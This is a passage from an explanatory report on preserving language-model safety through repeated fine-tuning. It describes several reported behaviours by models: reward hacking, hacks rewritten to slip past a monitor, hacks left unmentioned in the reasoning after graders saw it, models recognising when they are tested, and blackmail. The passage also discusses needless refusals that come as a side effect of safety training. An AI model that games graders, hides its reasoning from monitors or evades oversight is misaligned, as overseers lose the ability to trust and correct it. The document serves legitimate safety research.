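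Anthropic describes a similar separation in its April 2026 risk report on the language model Claude Mythos Preview. The company treats its audits and its monitoring of models, both during training and in use, as a test set, and does not develop fixes against them. When one reveals a problem, staff build a small, separate test that reproduces it and use that to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source. Developing a fix for blackmail by the model took several months under these rules, and the training data differed greatly from the test. Anthropic has left some behaviours alone, such as a model reporting its users to outsiders, because it has not yet studied their causes closely enough to fix them this way.

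Anthropic acknowledges that it sometimes acts on the results of the held-out checks, so these results indirectly influence training. It considers the risk of overfitting low for this model.

An experiment in the same report suggests how quickly adaptation can defeat a check. One of Anthropic's monitors looks for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high training score without doing the task as intended. The company took examples that the monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be harder to detect. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still caught every type of hack often enough to rate it a severe issue. When the model had up to ten rounds, with five variants in each, and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic calls the second set-up unrealistically hostile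 because it does not train its models against this monitor, so the monitor's value depends on the company continuing to keep it out of training.

### Getting by with fewer labels

Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month manageable, because two to four engineers can produce them in a day at two seconds per label. A doctor judging medical answers will be slower. At one minute per answer, even the 6,279 labels needed for a five-point tolerance would take more than 100 hours.

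The number falls sharply if the new model rarely disagrees with the old one. For each example, the difference between the two models is +1 if only the new one is right, −1 if only the old one is right, and 0 otherwise. If at most 10% of the predictions differ, at least 90% of these values are zero, so their average varies little by chance. This is the same advantage that a paired test exploits. Hoeffding's inequality ignores it, but Bennett's inequality makes use of it:

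n = ln(4H/δ) / (p × h(ε/p)), where h(u) = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) − u

Here p is the largest share of predictions that may differ. With p = 0.1, a one-point tolerance and a reliability of 0.9999, 32 comparisons with hidden results need about 29,000 labels. With visible results, 2^H replaces H and the comparisons need about 67,000 labels. The basic method needs 267,385 labels with hidden results and 641,684 with visible results, because it estimates the accuracy of each model separately.

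The team can reduce the labelling further by labelling only the examples on which the two models disagree, since the others cannot affect the difference in accuracy. It can find those examples without any labels by running both models. One comparison then takes 2,188 labels, or about three hours of work at five seconds each. Allowing for repeated testing with 32 visible results would roughly triple that.

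These savings suit the pedestrian detector better than the hospital's model. It is easy to check whether two detectors report a pedestrian in the same place, but two language models will word almost every answer differently, so the hospital cannot tell which answers differ in safety until a judge has read them. The hospital can use an automatic judge on every answer and have doctors check the prompts on which its verdict changed, but it will then miss any dangerous change that the automatic judge fails to detect.

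### When the check becomes part of the training

Adaptive overfitting works through the developers' choices, but training can also teach a model to exploit a check directly if the check influences the rewards. In the hospital, a doctor who finds an unsafe answer in the safety suite may write a better one and save it with the week's other corrections. The next candidate trains on that correction and passes the test prompt, perhaps without becoming safer on similar questions. One precaution is to put a *canary string*, a distinctive marker, in every test file so that software can find the file and remove it from the training data. Anthropic does this with public test sets.

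Keeping a check out of training is harder when the model itself produces the evidence. Developers often use a second model to search a language model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, for signs of cheating or harmful plans. OpenAI found such a monitor very effective on programming tasks, where it caught a model trying to bypass the tests its code had to pass. During that training run, the model discovered two hacks that worked in nearly all the training tasks.

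In reinforcement learning, a *grader*, which may be a program or another language model, scores each attempt at a task, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader can read the model's reasoning, the model can earn a higher score by still taking a shortcut but no longer mentioning it. Developers who include a safety measure in the loss need a separate measure to check the result. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that they had accidentally applied graders or penalties to written reasoning.

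OpenAI disclosed its case in May 2026. It had earlier described its commitment not to put optimisation pressure directly on written reasoning, in an article announcing reports on reasoning that would start with GPT-5.4 Thinking. That model was one of those affected. OpenAI found the error by building a system that automatically detects such grading and running it on past training runs, according to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw a draft of OpenAI's account. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts.

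OpenAI then checked for damage by comparing the scores of graders that could see the reasoning with those of graders that could not. These scores agreed about as often as those of two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. OpenAI also used the monitorability score from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, to measure how well a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and found no difference in the score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

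Redwood Research mostly agreed that serious damage was unlikely and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused, but it disputed how much the measurements could rule out. Suppose the model mentioned a harmful goal in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and the grader penalized it only then. That would be 15 in every million attempts overall, too few to show up in a comparison of graders, yet the model might still learn not to mention the goal. The monitorability score could stay the same because the rest of the reasoning would not have changed. Redwood put the probability that training had suppressed evidence of this kind at roughly 3%.

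Whether such a weak signal can change a model depends on the amount of training, which OpenAI treats as a commercial secret. Redwood guessed that the total was ten trillion tokens. In that case, even if seeing the reasoning changed the grader's score in only 1% of the affected attempts, about 1.5 billion tokens would be involved. OpenAI had also run experiments in which it deliberately showed graders the reasoning, and certain properties of the reasoning did not change. Nearly all of these experiments had more affected attempts than the training of the released models. Redwood found this convincing for those properties but wanted similar experiments on rare admissions of bad intentions. It also noted that a reader who did not trust OpenAI to report its evidence fairly would have no reason to be convinced.

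The error at Anthropic affected more of the training. The company reports that a technical fault let the program that calculates rewards see the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The fault was limited to tasks that involved operating graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the fault changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to reason invisibly or keep secrets.

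In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model solved the problems just as well, so it was apparently not hiding information in its choice of words. The result is only partly reassuring, because a paraphrase can't reveal what the model left out.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* directs its criticism at the company's procedures. A separate fault had already exposed reasoning in less than 0.01% of the samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training, and the authors argue that Anthropic should have changed its procedures then. In their view, someone who read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward program received would probably have found the larger fault within a few hours. The arithmetic supports them. If 8% of episodes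 contain the fault, the probability that a random sample of 100 includes at least one is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9998

At OpenAI's fault rate of 1.5%, reading 100 samples would have a 78% chance of finding the fault, and reading 200 would raise this to 95%. If the fault were in only 0.01% of samples, reading 100 would find it only about 1% of the time. For such cases, the paper suggests an automatic check that changes only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the grader is reading the reasoning, which it should not see. The paper acknowledges that its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic is speculative, and adds that the company's risk report relies little on being able to monitor written reasoning.

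The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its graders away from the reasoning. OpenAI's disclosure came later, so even specialists could not tell from the outside whether the graders had seen the reasoning.

The clearest measurement of harm comes from Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small run that was not part of any released model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features typical of hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to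 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start of training became 126 by the end. On that assumption, silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned in its reasoning fell from 89 to 80. A team that counted only the mentioned hacks would have recorded a 10% improvement. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training signal, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline.

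Google's result shows that direct pressure can do great damage, and that the usual monitor would report this damage as progress. It does not show that the models from OpenAI and Anthropic changed as much, because Google's penalty targeted the shortcuts themselves, whereas OpenAI could detect no effect of the reasoning on its graders' scores. Cheng raises a separate concern, that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any other current model. Nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

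Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. Redwood Research points out that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, which could pass on a habit of leaving things out of the reasoning. Rewarding only the final answers can also change the reasoning, because a model may apply what it learns about writing answers to its reasoning. Redwood considers it very plausible that both effects matter more than OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading. A team that relies on reading the reasoning should therefore measure in every cycle how much the reasoning still reveals, even if the team is sure that no grader has seen it.

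### When the checking tool stops working

Even if a team keeps its test data secret and keeps the check out of training, the check can give a false result because the network has changed since the checking tool was built. Some safety classifiers classify a network's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers by which it represents an input internally, rather than text. A team trains such a classifier on the embeddings of safe and unsafe inputs, and the classifier learns a boundary between them. When the team retrains the network, the same input produces different numbers, but the classifier still uses the old boundary.

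In an experiment on this *embedding drift*, a safety classifier's ROC-AUC fell from 85% to 50%. ROC-AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen unsafe input higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 50% is no better than chance. The classifier still returns a score for every input, and a team that looked only at the scores might mistake them for evidence that the candidate's safety had changed, or that it had stayed the same.

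Guard models do not depend on another network's embeddings, but fine-tuning can damage them, as it can any other language model. In another experiment, fine-tuning on harmless data reduced a guard model's refusal rate from 85% to zero. The hospital might fine-tune its guard so that it no longer flags ordinary questions about morphine. If the guard then flagged nothing at all, every candidate would pass, and the team might conclude that its new training data had made the candidates much safer.

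The hospital can detect both failures with a fixed set of answers that doctors have labelled, perhaps 100 safe and 100 unsafe. In each cycle, the judge labels these again before it labels the candidate's answers. If it used to recognise 90 of the unsafe answers and now recognises 60, the team has to repair it before interpreting the candidate's score. The set needs safe answers because a judge that flagged everything would recognise all 100 unsafe ones. The team should also add recent answers from time to time, since a judge that works well on last year's model may label answers less accurately when the new model writes in a different style.

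A classifier that reads embeddings needs a stricter version of this check. The team has to run the labelled texts through the candidate and test the classifier on the new embeddings. If the team reuses stored embeddings from the reference version, the classifier will do as well as before even if the candidate has changed. When performance has dropped, the team can retrain the classifier on the candidate's embeddings, but it will then be scoring the two versions with different classifiers. Comparing the raw scores is risky because, as Kaplan found, harmless training can also move internal measures a long way.

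Anthropic tested its monitor for reward hacking in a similar way, using data it knew to be bad. The monitor reliably detected several datasets that earlier research had shown to make models broadly misaligned, and it caught about 90% of the reward hacks often enough to rate them severe. It sometimes missed models that did only the part of a task that would be graded. It also missed a model that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it, and in one case it classed an attempt to misuse a tool as inefficiency. A team can use a list of such failures to see which problems may be present even when the monitor reports none, and can repeat the test after each change to the monitor or the model to see whether the list has grown.

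Even a perfect judge can only label the behaviour it sees, and models may recognise that they are being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic, using tools that read the network's internal activity, found signs of this in about 29% of Mythos Preview's behavioural test transcripts, without any mention in the written reasoning.

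## Training so that updates disturb safety less

Tests can detect that a candidate has become less safe only after it has been trained. A team can also change the training so that it does less damage to safety. A network that learns a new task often gets worse at an old one that uses the same weights. This problem is called *catastrophic forgetting*, and researchers worked on it long before there were chatbots. The hospital can try the same remedies by treating the refusal of harmful requests as the old task and its weekly corrections as the new one.

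How much a remedy should help depends on what goes wrong inside the weights. Researchers have four explanations for this, which only partly agree. Nearly all the evidence comes from language models with 14 billion weights or fewer. Much of it uses the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Despite the name, most of these requests are plain questions.

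### Gradients that conflict

The *gradient* is the full list of slopes, one for each weight, that the procedure calculates in a training step. Suppose the hospital calculates one gradient, t, from the week's corrections and another, s, from a set of safety examples. After a small step on the corrections alone,

change in safety loss ≈ −learning rate × (t · s)

where t · s means multiplying the two slopes for each weight and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, the step also improves safety. If it is negative, the gradients conflict and the step makes safety worse.

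If this explanation is right, a team can preserve safety by leaving out the conflicting examples. *GradShield* (2026) applies this idea to each training example separately, treating an example as harmful if training on it would lower a safety score. To save computing time, the method estimates this effect using a single safety prompt and the model as it was before fine-tuning.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 6.2% of harmful requests at the start. After they fine-tuned all its weights on 100 random examples from Alpaca, it answered 76.2%. With 100 low-conflict examples, whose gradients were least similar to those of openly harmful data, it still answered 52.7%. In six such comparisons, using two ways of ranking the examples and three versions of the model, the low-conflict examples did less damage than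 the random ones in five and more in one. Conflict therefore seems to affect how much safety is lost, but removing the worst examples does not prevent the loss. If the ranking reflects only the gradients at the start of training, the remaining examples may also come into conflict later.

### Curvature that bends the path

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a reason why gradients that do not conflict at first might do so later. They treat a change to the weights as a movement in a space with one dimension per weight. For small movements,

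loss of safety ≈ ½ × Δwᵀ F Δw

where Δw is the list of weight changes and F is the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how strongly the model's answers to safety prompts react to a movement in each direction. If only a few directions matter, a random movement should be almost harmless. With 1,000 sensitive directions among 8 billion, only about one eight-millionth of the movement's squared length would fall in them on average. Yet harmless fine-tuning often damages safety, so its movements cannot be random in this sense.

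The paper's answer is a set of three conditions, which it calls the Alignment Instability Condition:

- Nearly all the sensitivity lies in a few directions.
- Fine-tuning starts out almost at right angles to those directions.
- As the weights move, the gradient of the new task turns, and the path bends towards the sensitive directions.

The third condition works like a constant sideways acceleration, whose strength the paper calls γ. The distance moved into the sensitive region is close to zero at first and then grows as ½γt², where t is the training time. (In this formula, distance already takes account of how sensitive each direction is.) Because the loss of safety grows with the square of the distance, it is at least about

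½ × (½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

If the new task pushes into the sensitive directions only later in training, doubling the training time multiplies the loss of safety by 16. If it pushes into them from the start, the loss begins sooner but grows only with the square of the time. The theory therefore predicts that safety can look unaffected early in training and then fall quickly, so an early test that finds no change is weak evidence about the finished candidate.

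The fourth-power law assumes that the original model already gives ideal answers to safety prompts, and it holds only for an initial stretch of training, which may be short. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, training on 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate about as much as training on 5,000 did.

Springer and colleagues also did not test the law by tracking safety over time. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, confirmed that the sensitivity lies in few directions, and calculated how far each finished update reached into those directions. When they trained all the weights, updates that reached further mostly produced more harmful models, but with LoRA they found no clear relation. They did not calculate the third condition, on which the fourth-power law depends, because it takes too much computing. They call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable" when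 all three conditions hold, but nobody has measured how often that happens. Two of their LoRA fine-tunes, on dialogue summaries and mathematics, left a Llama model as safe as before.

### A refusal signal that no longer decides the answer

Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests intact but breaks *routing*, their term for the link between that recognition and the answer. To look for routing, they translated the model's internal state after each layer into the words it would produce at that point. In a safety-trained Llama model, refusal words became stronger than compliance words in the last layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, refusal words still gained strength on the way through the network, but compliance words gained more.

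The best evidence for this account is that a few safety examples can repair the model. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. A model that had lost its knowledge of what is harmful would probably need more.

Two other results are weaker evidence. Making each answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut one model's attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%, but a refusal naturally follows an apology, whatever the model has recognised. Copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. However, the model computes its next word almost directly from that state, so copying it would restore the refusal wherever the fault lay.

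The 2026 paper *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* found something similar with a different method. After fine-tuning had destroyed a model's safety, its internal representations were almost unchanged, with an average similarity above 0.988 out of a maximum of 1. The largest changes were in layers 28 to 32, close to the output, for code and finance, and in layers 18 to 22 for medicine.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found that freezing the layers that matter for refusal can help when a few harmful examples slip into the data by accident. With more harmful examples, however, changes in the unfrozen layers still made the model stop refusing.

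### Learning to stop refusing

The fourth explanation concerns which behavior the training examples change. Suppose the hospital's model refuses a nurse's ordinary question about morphine, and a doctor replaces the refusal with a correct answer. The example is harmless, but it trains the model to answer where it used to refuse, just as a harmful example would. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that this change can carry over to harmful requests.

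One experiment compared four sets of 100 harmless examples that had the same answers but differently worded questions. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the questions in the four sets. The more questions in a set it had refused, the more harmful it became after training on that set, with average scores of 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 on a scale from 1 to 5. Training on the original wording left the score at 1.00. Each result comes from a single training run.

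The change carries over only if the model cannot fit the examples more narrowly. In another experiment, the model initially refused 94% of the questions in one set and 91% in another. It answered 5% of harmful requests after training on the first set and 69% after training on the second. The questions in the first set shared an obvious surface feature, so the model could learn to make an exception for them. Wang and colleagues cannot yet tell in advance whether a dataset allows such a shortcut.

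Before each training run, the hospital can still check for the warning sign by putting the week's training questions to the reference version and counting the refusals, which takes little compute. A filter for harmful content would not replace this check. One such filter flagged none of the examples in Wang and colleagues' main dataset, yet training on that dataset made all three of their models more harmful.

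### Where the explanations disagree

In both the curvature and routing accounts, safety depends on a few sensitive directions, but the accounts differ on how sensitive the safe model is to begin with. Springer and colleagues argue that small movements in those directions already do great harm. Guo and colleagues measured absolute sensitivity and found that safety training reduced it about a hundredfold in most layers, and that harmless fine-tuning then raised it 11-fold in one part of the last layer. If Guo and colleagues are right, measurements on the original model will miss some of the directions that become dangerous during training.

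Another apparent conflict is probably due to the training method. Wang and colleagues found that training on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples did no harm, while Guo and colleagues found that it destroyed most of the model's safety. But Wang and colleagues used LoRA, and when Guo and colleagues also used it, the attack success rate was only 2.4% with 100 examples, though it reached 44.8% with 5,000. Guo and colleagues also tried a method that moves the weights toward flat regions, where small changes in the weights have little effect on the loss. It protected Llama less well than LoRA, with attack success rates of 63.3% and 68.5%.

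More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, replacing refusals with answers may be one cause of conflicting gradients. But the explanations lead to different recommendations: removing conflicting examples, continuing to track the sensitive directions, protecting or repairing the last steps before the output, or looking for examples that train refusals away.

### Safety examples and a frozen reference version

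The simplest countermeasure is to mix safety examples into every round of training. For the pedestrian detector, this means including images of wheelchair users each time. For a language model, it means harmful requests with good refusals. A team can also penalise the candidate for moving away from the reference version's behaviour. Both fit into one formula:

loss = error on the new task + β × error on the safety examples + α × distance from the reference version

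*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) tested the two additions separately and together, in an experiment that resembles the hospital's repeated cycles. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B were fine-tuned with LoRA on three tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Without protection, both models ended less safe than they began in all six task orders. On average, Mistral's attack success rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% and Llama's from 5.8% to 33.5%.

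The order of training mattered a great deal. Llama's rate after the science questions was 10.4% when they came first, but averaged 47.7% when they came last. A team that tested the science data on a fresh model would have badly underestimated its effect on a model that had already had other training.

To protect safety, the researchers added the same 500 examples to the 5,000 of each task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that looks harmful with a helpful answer. They measured the distance between the candidate and the original model by comparing the scores that each gave to every possible next token in these answers. The table gives averages over three of the orders. "Harmless refused" is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

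| Training | Mistral: harmful answered | Mistral: harmless refused | Llama: harmful answered | Llama: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No protection | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Safety examples | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distance penalty | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on safety examples makes the model refuse too much. The distance penalty keeps the model roughly as it was, so it preserves Mistral's willingness to help with harmful requests and Llama's excessive caution. Which method is better depends on the version the team starts from. Scores on the three tasks were similar with every method, so a team checking only those scores would not have noticed that Mistral refused most suspicious-looking harmless requests after training on safety examples. When half of the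 500 examples were harmless requests, Mistral's refusal rate on such requests fell by 11 to 15 points, but the share of harmful requests it answered rose by 1 to 6 points. The hospital should therefore include plenty of legitimate questions about overdoses and morphine among its safety examples.

A common measure of distance is the *KL divergence*. For each next token it is

sum over all possible tokens of p × ln(p/q)

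where p is the reference version's probability for the token and q is the candidate's. Suppose the reference version begins a refusal with a probability of 90% and an answer with 10%. If the candidate has the same probabilities, the distance is zero. If it is undecided at 50% each, the distance is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses this penalty on safety prompts because an ordinary safety example rewards only one particular refusal, whereas the reference version's probabilities also show how likely it considers every alternative. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) concentrates the penalty on safety-related tokens, which leaves the model freer to change the rest of its answer.

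As with test limits, the reference version has to stay frozen over many cycles, because comparing each candidate only with last week's version would let small losses add up. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared the model with the original version throughout all three tasks.

### Protecting important weights

*Elastic weight consolidation* needs no safety examples during fine-tuning. Before it, the team estimates how important each weight is for safety, and then adds a penalty for changing the important ones:

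loss = error on the new task + sum over all weights of (λ/2) × importance × (new weight − old weight)²

Each importance value is a diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix and concerns a single weight, so elastic weight consolidation ignores how weights act together. Suppose the loss of safety is ½(a + b)², where a and b are the changes to two weights. If both weights rise by 1, the loss is 2. If one rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the effects cancel and the loss is zero. With λ = 1, the penalty is 1 in both cases, which is too low for the first change and discourages the second even though it is harmless.

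This may help explain its poor results in *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025), which compared several methods on the same model. The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned it on harmless data. The last two methods in the table also used stored safety examples, equal to 5% of the new data.

| Method | Maths: harmful answered | Maths score | Code: harmful answered | Code score |
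|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% | 24.8 | 46.4% | 20.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 23.8 | 8.7% | 8.5 |
| Matching internal states on task data | 2.7% | 20.4 | 4.3% | 18.9 |
| Projecting conflicting gradients | 0.9% | 22.6 | 0.4% | 20.7 |
| Matching stored outputs on safety data | 0.5% | 22.0 | 0.5% | 18.9 |

Elastic weight consolidation left most of the damage to safety in place on mathematics. It protected safety much better on code, but the model learned less than half as well.

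The last row shows essentially the same distance penalty that left Mistral answering 46.7% of harmful requests. It did far better here because this model had just had thorough safety training, so it had good behaviour to preserve. Alssum and colleagues also found that the method needs few examples. With 10% harmful examples in the mathematics data, the attack success rate was 2.3% with 250 stored safety examples and 3.5% with 50. Needless refusals again increased, from 1.3% to 14.4% in that setting. Matching internal states raised them only to 3.0%, but it failed when the share of harmful examples reached 20%, with an attack success rate of 55.6%.

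### Projecting updates away from safety

If conflicting gradients are the problem, a team can remove the part that conflicts. The projection method in the table calculates both gradients, and whenever t · s is negative it replaces t with

t′ = t − (t · s)/(s · s) × s

In a model with only two weights, a task gradient t = (3, −1) and a safety gradient s = (0, 1), the product t · s is −1. The corrected gradient is (3, 0), so the step still improves the task but no longer pushes the second weight in the harmful direction. This correction guarantees that a small enough step does not raise the average loss on the stored safety examples, but the guarantee does not cover other prompts or a long series of larger steps. When 10% of the examples in the new data were harmful, the attack success rates rose to between 6.8% and 16.6%.

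SafeLoRA corrects the update after training. It takes the difference between the model's weights before and after its original safety training, and projects onto it the parts of the LoRA update that point too far away from it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied SafeLoRA to their unprotected models. Llama's attack success rate fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but its needless refusals rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. Mistral's attack success rate rose slightly, from 69.6% to 72.4%. In a separate run with Mistral, projecting more of the update reduced the rate from 77.5% to 50.4%, so a setting that works for one model may not help another.

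Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that it is not enough to constrain the weights. A layer multiplies its input h by its weights W, and for small changes

change in result ≈ W × (change in h) + (change in W) × h

Even if W barely changes, the input can, because earlier layers have changed. And if a team keeps the internal activity the same only on certain test prompts, altered weights can still produce different results on others. (If a team froze every weight in the network, the inputs could not change either, so the argument concerns methods that restrict only some of the weights or some of their movements.)

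Their method, CWAC, constrains both. Before fine-tuning, the team runs the original model on harmful prompts that it refuses and records the inputs to certain layers. It finds the directions in which these inputs have almost no component, and builds a matrix Π that confines every weight update to them. For a recorded input x,

(W + ΔW × Π) × x ≈ W × x

so the layer treats these prompts as before. The team also trains a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. During fine-tuning, it penalises changes in the features connected with refusal:

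loss = error on the new task + λ × average squared change in the safety features

After ordinary fine-tuning on three harmless tasks, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of harmful prompts. With CWAC, the rate was 9.8%, and accuracy on the tasks was slightly higher. The best of five other methods reached 17.6% and lost more than 13 points of accuracy. After fine-tuning on medical questions, the rate was 8.7% with CWAC and 53.1% without protection. Each of CWAC's constraints also helped on its own, but combining them worked best.

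On medical questions, two other methods made Gemma-2-9B safer than CWAC did. CWAC's advantage also shrank at high learning rates, where its rate of unsafe answers rose from 35% to 68%. The main results cover task accuracy, unsafe answers and general instruction-following, but not needless refusals, which were the main drawback of other methods. CWAC also requires full access to the weights and an autoencoder trained on about 100 million tokens, so it is a large investment for a hospital.

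### The objection to first-order methods

Springer and colleagues object to projection and all other first-order methods, which consider only the slope at the current point. If the training path bends towards the sensitive directions, a correction based on the starting point protects the model only for a while. They call projection a "snapshot solution" unless the team keeps updating it.

The objection applies most directly to CWAC's weight constraint, which is calculated once from the original model. It applies less to the projection method that Alssum and colleagues tested, because that method compares the gradients again during training. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) describes a method for guard models that penalizes changes in safety-related internal activity and re-estimates every 50 steps how much each direction should count. That answers part of the objection, but Springer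 and colleagues also expect the directions themselves to rotate.

Penalties on the candidate's outputs avoid much of the problem because they depend on how far the behaviour has moved, whether the path was straight or curved. CWAC's penalty on internal features works similarly, which may be one reason the combination did better than projection alone.

Experiments with successive updates partly support the objection. In *SafeAnchor* (2026), a model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 over three fine-tunes with ordinary LoRA. With SafeGrad, which adjusts conflicting gradients, the score still fell to 67.4, losing between 7 and 9 points each time. With the paper's own method, which combines projection with safety examples and a penalty on changed outputs, it ended at 85.2. These results fit the curvature account but do not prove it, since small errors from any source would also add up.

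### A defence that made the model less safe

A countermeasure can harm safety more than the fine-tuning it is meant to correct. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* compared several countermeasures on harmless medical and financial data, starting from a model with an attack success rate of 4.5%.

| Method | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 14% | 81% |
| Vaccine | 99% | 94% |
| SAP | 21.5% | 73.5% |
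| Elastic weight consolidation | 9.5% | 78.5% |
| RepNoise | 10.0% | 88.5% |
| The paper's own method | 4.0% | 2.0% |

Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representation of the text during training so that the model learns to withstand such disturbances. It chooses the direction that most increases the error on the training data. According to the paper, this direction leads towards harmful behaviour when the data contains no harmful examples. SAP relies on a detector trained on harmful examples. The detector never responds to harmless data, so SAP's disturbances become arbitrary on such data. Both methods were meant for data that someone has contaminated with harmful examples, but the hospital's data is mostly harmless.

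The paper's own method instead searches for the disturbance that moves the model's outputs furthest from those of a frozen safe version, and trains the model to stay close to that version even then. It also penalises changes in the most vulnerable layers. On code, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time, and the model solved 78% of the programming problems, compared with 72% after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers were testing their own method, and an independent comparison could be less favourable.

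Among the older methods, elastic weight consolidation looks useful in medicine but nearly useless in finance, so a hospital or financial company that relied on the other's experience could easily choose the wrong method.

### Why the candidate still needs testing

For the hospital, a reasonable start is LoRA, a few hundred safety examples that include many harmless questions, and a penalty for moving away from a frozen version that doctors have approved. This should reduce the number of failed candidates and the work of repairing them. The team still can't assume that this week's candidate is safe, because none of these methods comes with a proof about the finished network, and their protection depends on the model, the amount of data, the order of the updates and settings such as the learning rate, some of which change every week.

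Measuring a network's internal activity cannot replace the safety suite either. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the *refusal direction*, the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful and on harmless prompts. In Mistral, the distance penalty kept this direction almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.976 to the original, and the model answered 46.7% of harmful requests. With safety examples, the similarity fell to 0.718 and the model answered 1.0%. Unprotected fine-tuning produced a similar value, 0.737, but the model answered 69.6%, so a team couldn't have used this measurement alone to tell the safest of the three models from the most dangerous.

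The team should also rerun the suite, including the harmless prompts, whenever it changes the protection, since needless refusals are the most common side effect. It should also rerun the suite after a repair. Training on ten safety examples may be enough to make a model refuse harmful requests again, but it changes the weights and so produces a new candidate.

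## Proving that an update keeps a property

A safety suite tests a finite number of inputs, and penalties during training only make a loss of safety less likely. For some networks, a team can prove that a candidate behaves correctly on every input in a stated range. A program that attempts such proofs is called a *verifier*. The team can run a verifier on each candidate, reuse the reference version's proof to save time, or certify a range of weights before the next training run.

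### How a verifier works

In an invented example, a detector has one input x, the brightness of a scene with a pedestrian in it, from 0 at dusk to 1 at noon. It has two neurons, a and b, and one output, y:

a = max(0, 2x)

b = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = a − b + 0.5

The function max(0, …), known as *ReLU*, replaces negative numbers with zero. The detector reports the pedestrian if y is positive, so the property to prove is that y is positive for every brightness from 0 to 1.

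The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, works out the range of each number in turn. Over the whole range of brightness, a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1. The lowest y these ranges allow is 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the proof fails, even though the property is true. No brightness gives both a = 0 and b = 1, but the method treats the two ranges as if they were independent. Splitting the input range in half solves the problem:

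| Range of x | Range of a | Range of b | Lowest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

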